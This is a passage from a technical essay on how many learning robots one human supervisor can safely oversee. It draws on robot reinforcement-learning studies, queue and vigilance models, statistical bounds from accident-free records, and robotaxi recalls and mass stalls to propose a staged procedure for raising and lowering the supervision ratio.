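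A shared fence can reduce throughput. Suppose ten arms share one fenced area, and the supervisor goes in for a minute each time an arm calls. Every arm stops when someone enters, so the fleet runs for a minute on average and then stands still for a minute. On average, only five arms are working instead of 7.9. Giving each arm its own enclosure avoids this.

Slow hazards create little conflict between collecting more data and being able to intervene, even without a fence. A supervisor who only watches can catch every 60-second hazard with either five robots or ten, so doubling the fleet gives about 1.8 times the data without reducing safety, as long as someone else helps the robots. Adding that second person halves the supervision ratio, so a project should count both people when it calculates the cost of its data.

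Even when nothing can go wrong, tending robots takes time that the supervisor could spend giving demonstrations. In the queue model, a supervisor with five robots has about 34 free minutes an hour, enough for 17 two-minute demonstrations. With ten robots, the supervisor has 13 free minutes, enough for six. If each robot makes 15 attempts an hour and succeeds in half of them, the five extra robots add about 26 autonomous successes an hour but leave time for about ten fewer demonstrations. That is fewer than three successes for each demonstration lost. In the tape-hanging task, 30 extra demonstrations helped far more than 320 autonomous successes, even though there were more than ten times as many successes. For a task like that, a fully fenced fleet of ten robots per person could learn more slowly than a fleet of five.

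## Changing the ratio as the robots learn

Projects usually justify raising the supervision ratio over time with a three-step argument. Learning lowers the intervention rate, fewer interventions free the supervisor's attention, and that attention can go to more robots. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the first step, at least for one robot practising one task. The evidence for the other two is much weaker. A bad update that reaches every robot can also cause as many calls for help in one minute as the fleet normally makes in ten.

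### How far the intervention rate falls

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, trained a wheeled, two-armed robot. They left its existing policy unchanged and trained a small second policy that adds corrections to the first one's movements. One operator watched and took over when the robot was about to fail but could still recover, for example when the gripper began to open beside the plate. The share of recorded steps under the operator's control fell from roughly 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end.

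The table gives the scores over 20 trials per task. The last column is for a policy that only imitated the operator's corrections.

| Task | Training time | Score before | Score after | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread on a plate | 25 minutes | 50% | 95% | 10% |
| Sweep up litter | 30 minutes | 45% | 90% | 5% |
| Carry bread between tables | 40 minutes | 22.5% | 40% | 5% |

Corrections don't automatically improve a robot, since the same kind of help made the imitating policy far worse than the one it started from. A low intervention rate doesn't guarantee that the robot works, either. On the third task, which gave half credit for picking up the bread, the robot still scored only 40%. Gong and colleagues mainly blame the hardware, because the arm often couldn't reach the bread and the wheels stuck after long use. An operator who steps in only when a failure is recoverable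 can do little about these problems, so they may hardly raise the intervention rate.

The operator's rules affect the rate too. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robot arms on eight tasks, such as closing a bin and hanging a decorative knot on a hook. They had noticed that stepping in at every small mistake made the policy dependent on the person, so they wrote a procedure for the operators:

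1. Control the robot fully for the first three to five attempts.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly wrong, don't intervene. Let it explore until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes badly wrong twice at the same point, step in before that point on the next attempt.
4. After five failures in a row, do the whole task for it once.

Their intervention ratio is the number of steps under human control divided by the total steps in an attempt. Suppose an arm with a limit of 90 steps goes off course at step 20. If the operator corrects it for 30 steps and it finishes at step 80, the ratio is 38%. If the operator follows the second rule, the arm wanders until step 90 and the ratio is 0%, although the policy made the same mistake. The first rule also sets the ratio to 100% at the start, so the ratio is almost bound to fall. Zhao and colleagues say that people can't follow the procedure strictly,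 so nobody knows how much of the decline comes from the rules.

Letting a robot wander was acceptable because software kept each arm inside a small box around its task. A wheeled robot in an office has no such box, so letting it wander could send it towards a staircase.

The ratio also did not predict the final result. HG-DAgger, a human-gated method that learns only by imitation, needed about as much intervention as the other methods, or less. On the knot task, its success rate later dropped to 40% as the operators added imperfect corrections, while Zhao and colleagues' method reached 100% after an hour.

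*ARMADA* also reports a fall in intervention rate, which it defines differently. But all three studies trained robots on single tasks, and none measured how many robots a supervisor could take on afterwards.

### Whether fewer interventions free attention

Dividing 100% by the intervention rate would give five robots per person at 20% and 33 at 3%, but the rate leaves out time spent watching, as it does for *UniIntervene++*. The operator in Gong and colleagues' experiment had to watch the robot to catch failures while they were still recoverable, even in the last minutes, when there was almost nothing to correct. Gong and colleagues state that every run needs a supervising operator and that the policies aren't yet reliable enough to run unsupervised around people.

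The vigilance research suggests that watching also gets harder as corrections become rarer. If a correction lasts 10 seconds, a robot under human control 20% of the time needs one every 50 seconds. At 1%, it needs one about every 17 minutes, and the supervisor has little reason to keep looking in between.

Supervisors might also lose skill as corrections become rarer, but this is less certain. One robot that needs correcting 20% of the time and ten robots that each need it 2% of the time both require 12 minutes of driving an hour, so a supervisor who takes on more robots as the rate falls gets as much practice as before. But the practice is different because the policy has learned the common cases, so the supervisor mostly handles unusual ones, each on a robot they have barely looked at.

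Operator skill matters to some training methods. Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a T-shaped block into place, with an unskilled one who needed 125. After an hour of training, their method succeeded about 74% of the time and varied little between the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, with a confidence range reaching down to 40%. A supervisor who is out of practice could therefore slow the learning meant to justify the higher ratio.

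The gain can also vanish when something changes. Zhao and colleagues tested their trained policies again while moving the object just as the robot reached for it or pushed it, with 15 trials per task:

| Task | Their method, undisturbed | Their method, disturbed | HG-DAgger, undisturbed | HG-DAgger, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 100% | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 67% | 47% | 53% | 27% |
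| Hang a knot | 100% | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% | 80% | 87% | 27% |

Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts an hour and fails 5% of them, so it needs help once an hour. If a new kind of object raises the failure rate to 47%, as the disturbance did for the knot, the robot needs help about every six minutes, and one person could keep up with only about a tenth as many robots. A new room or task could have a similar effect, but we can only guess its size until someone measures it.

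### Whether the robots become less dangerous

A robot that needs less help isn't necessarily safer. Zhao and colleagues gave their robots a reward of 10 for finishing the task and subtracted 0.05 for each step that didn't finish it. This scheme doesn't penalize an arm for knocking over a glass along the way, and it slightly rewards hurrying. Gong and colleagues did count a trial as failed if the robot broke a task's safety constraints, but their success rates account only for the dangers those constraints cover.

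Learning can increase the number of hazards per hour. After training, Gong and colleagues' robot put the bread on the plate in 235 steps instead of 342, so it could make 46% more attempts in the same running time. If one attempt in 1,000 knocks something over both before and after training, hazards per hour rise by 46%, while the intervention rate falls by more than four-fifths. If the project then goes from one robot per person to ten, each supervisor has about 15 times as many hazards to watch for per hour.

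Robotaxis can need little help and still make dangerous mistakes. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), 11 Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and late November 2026. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the three cases on 9 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department called such incursions an imminent hazard because people were working in those lanes. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects no need for help, so its request rate stays low.

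### When the whole fleet fails together

Robots that share a policy also share its flaws. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed lanes and because cars didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Infobae reports that Waymo had already recalled about 3,900 cars in June for driving into freeway construction zones.

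Shared flaws can also make many robots call for help at once, which almost never happens in the queue model. If the ten robots in the earlier example are all running, the chance that eight of them stop independently within the next minute is about 1 in 4 million. But suppose the project installs a new policy on all ten that makes a robot freeze whenever a blue bin is in view. If eight of the robots have blue bins at their stations, all eight stall within a minute.

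The supervisor reaches the first robot at once and the last after 7 minutes, so the average wait is 3.5 minutes, about twice the usual 1 minute 44 seconds. This wait would be tolerable if it happened once, but the restarted robots still have the faulty policy. If each one runs for a minute and freezes again, a supervisor who does nothing but restart them keeps only one of the eight working on average. It is better to put the old version back on all ten robots before resetting any.

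The two robots that are still running may be the greater danger, because they also have the new policy and nobody looks at them for 8 minutes. In the glance model, a supervisor who does nothing but watch ten robots catches every 60-second hazard, but during this recovery the supervisor would catch none. The supervisor should therefore stop the whole fleet first, which loses a few minutes of work from two robots.

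Sharing a queue does not help supervisors if all their robots receive the update together, because two people with 20 robots then face 16 stalls. Updating a few robots first works better. The project could try the new version on two of the ten robots, chosen at random, and keep the old policy on the other eight. At least one of the two will then stall unless both lack a blue bin, and the chance of that is 1 in 45.

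### Robotaxis that stopped together

Robotaxis in the same fleet have stalled simultaneously several times. None of the reports attributes the stalls to a software update, so the case above is an inference, but the stalls show how simultaneous calls affect remote staff.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened the traffic lights in about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that they can go. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first five hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, the agents answered more slowly, and some cars waited at dark intersections. The company suspended its service 55 minutes later.

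Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that area, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that an ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

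In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and asked for confirmation only occasionally. Even so, requests from hundreds of cars at once caused a backlog. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, whose formula added waiting times to fan-out, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

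Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, and it can now notify its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer. The company wouldn't tell city officials its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police hadn't yet established the cause beyond a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost their connection to the company's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as their safety strategy required. Other drivers ran into the back of some of them. Stopping is often the safest response when a single car has a problem, but here it left dozens of cars standing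 on busy roads. The same column reports that a draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their own software.

Some stalls need people on site. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. A remote agent can't recharge a battery. Learning robots that start a shift fully charged will also run low at about the same time, unless someone staggers their charging.

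### How little a clean record proves

A project that has had no accidents for months may take this as a reason to add robots. Suppose harm happens at random, at a constant rate of λ events per robot-hour. The chance of seeing none in n robot-hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

With 1,000 clean robot-hours, the bound is 0.003 events per robot-hour, or one every 333 robot-hours. Ten robots with one supervisor, of which 7.9 work on average, collect 1,000 robot-hours in 16 eight-hour days. At the upper bound, they would cause harm every 42 hours, or about once a working week. Lowering the bound to one event in 10,000 robot-hours would take 30,000 clean robot-hours, or about 475 working days for those ten robots.

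A new policy weakens the record further, because the earlier hours were logged under a different policy. If the project installs a new version every night, each one runs for only about 63 robot-hours, and its bound is one event every 21 hours. Ten robots in one room also share the same light, objects and visitors. If harm depends on those conditions, 1,000 robot-hours could provide as little evidence as 100 independent hours, and the bound would be one event every 33 hours.

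A project's safety record also depends on how many robots each person supervised. A supervisor with five robots may have stopped accidents that the same person would miss with eight.

### A procedure for choosing and revising the ratio

No published study has tested a complete procedure for changing the ratio as robots learn. The steps below combine the evidence and the models, with the basis for each step given alongside it.

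1. List the hazards and time them. Staff can stage each one with harmless objects and measure the time from the first visible sign to the harm. In the glance model, a supervisor with N robots can count on catching only hazards that take at least 5N + 2 seconds, which is 27 seconds with five robots and 42 with eight. This cutoff is an inference from the model.

2. Protect physically against everything faster. ISO 10218 supports this step, but it is an inference that the protections have to grow with the ratio: a 30-second hazard that a supervisor of five robots can catch needs a barrier or a software limit before the ratio rises to eight.

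3. Measure activity time and interaction time on the real fleet, and include the time to notice a call and walk over. This step has the most published support, although mainly from simulated robots. In the earlier examples, the queue allows eight robots but watching for 30-second hazards allows only five, and the lower number applies. Even five is safe only if someone else helps the robots.

4. Rehearse simultaneous faults. Someone stops eight of the ten robots without warning, and times how long the supervisor takes to halt the other two and to get the last robot running again. The robotaxi stalls are a good reason for such drills, but whether drills improve the response is an inference.

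5. Raise the ratio one robot at a time, and test the supervisor with staged hazards at each level. Fan-out research supports adding robots until output stops rising, but it didn't measure harm. The staged hazards are an inference from the 3/n bound, since they give an answer much sooner than waiting for accidents. If the supervisor catches 20 out of 20, the share missed is below about 14% with 95% confidence. People who expect a test may be more alert than usual, so the real share could be higher.

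6. Lower the ratio after every update and every change of task, object or site. Published results support the reason for this: Zhao and colleagues' policies did worse when objects moved, and Yu and colleagues saw some tasks get worse after training on eight robots. How far to lower the ratio, and for how long, is an inference. A cautious project would try each new version on one or two robots with a person watching only them, and repeat the earlier steps before returning to the old ratio.

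Waymo's response to the closed lanes resembles the last step, although a regulator forced part of it. The company first changed where its cars could drive to avoid freeway closures, but three days later three more cars entered closed lanes. According to Kelety, it then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market and continued testing there with a specialist behind the wheel, a ratio of one car per person.

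A project that follows the last step and installs a new policy every night will never raise its ratio. It could instead keep most of the fleet on a fixed version for weeks while a few closely watched robots try the new ones. Most of the fleet would then collect data with an outdated policy, but the project needs enough hours on one version to learn anything about its safety.
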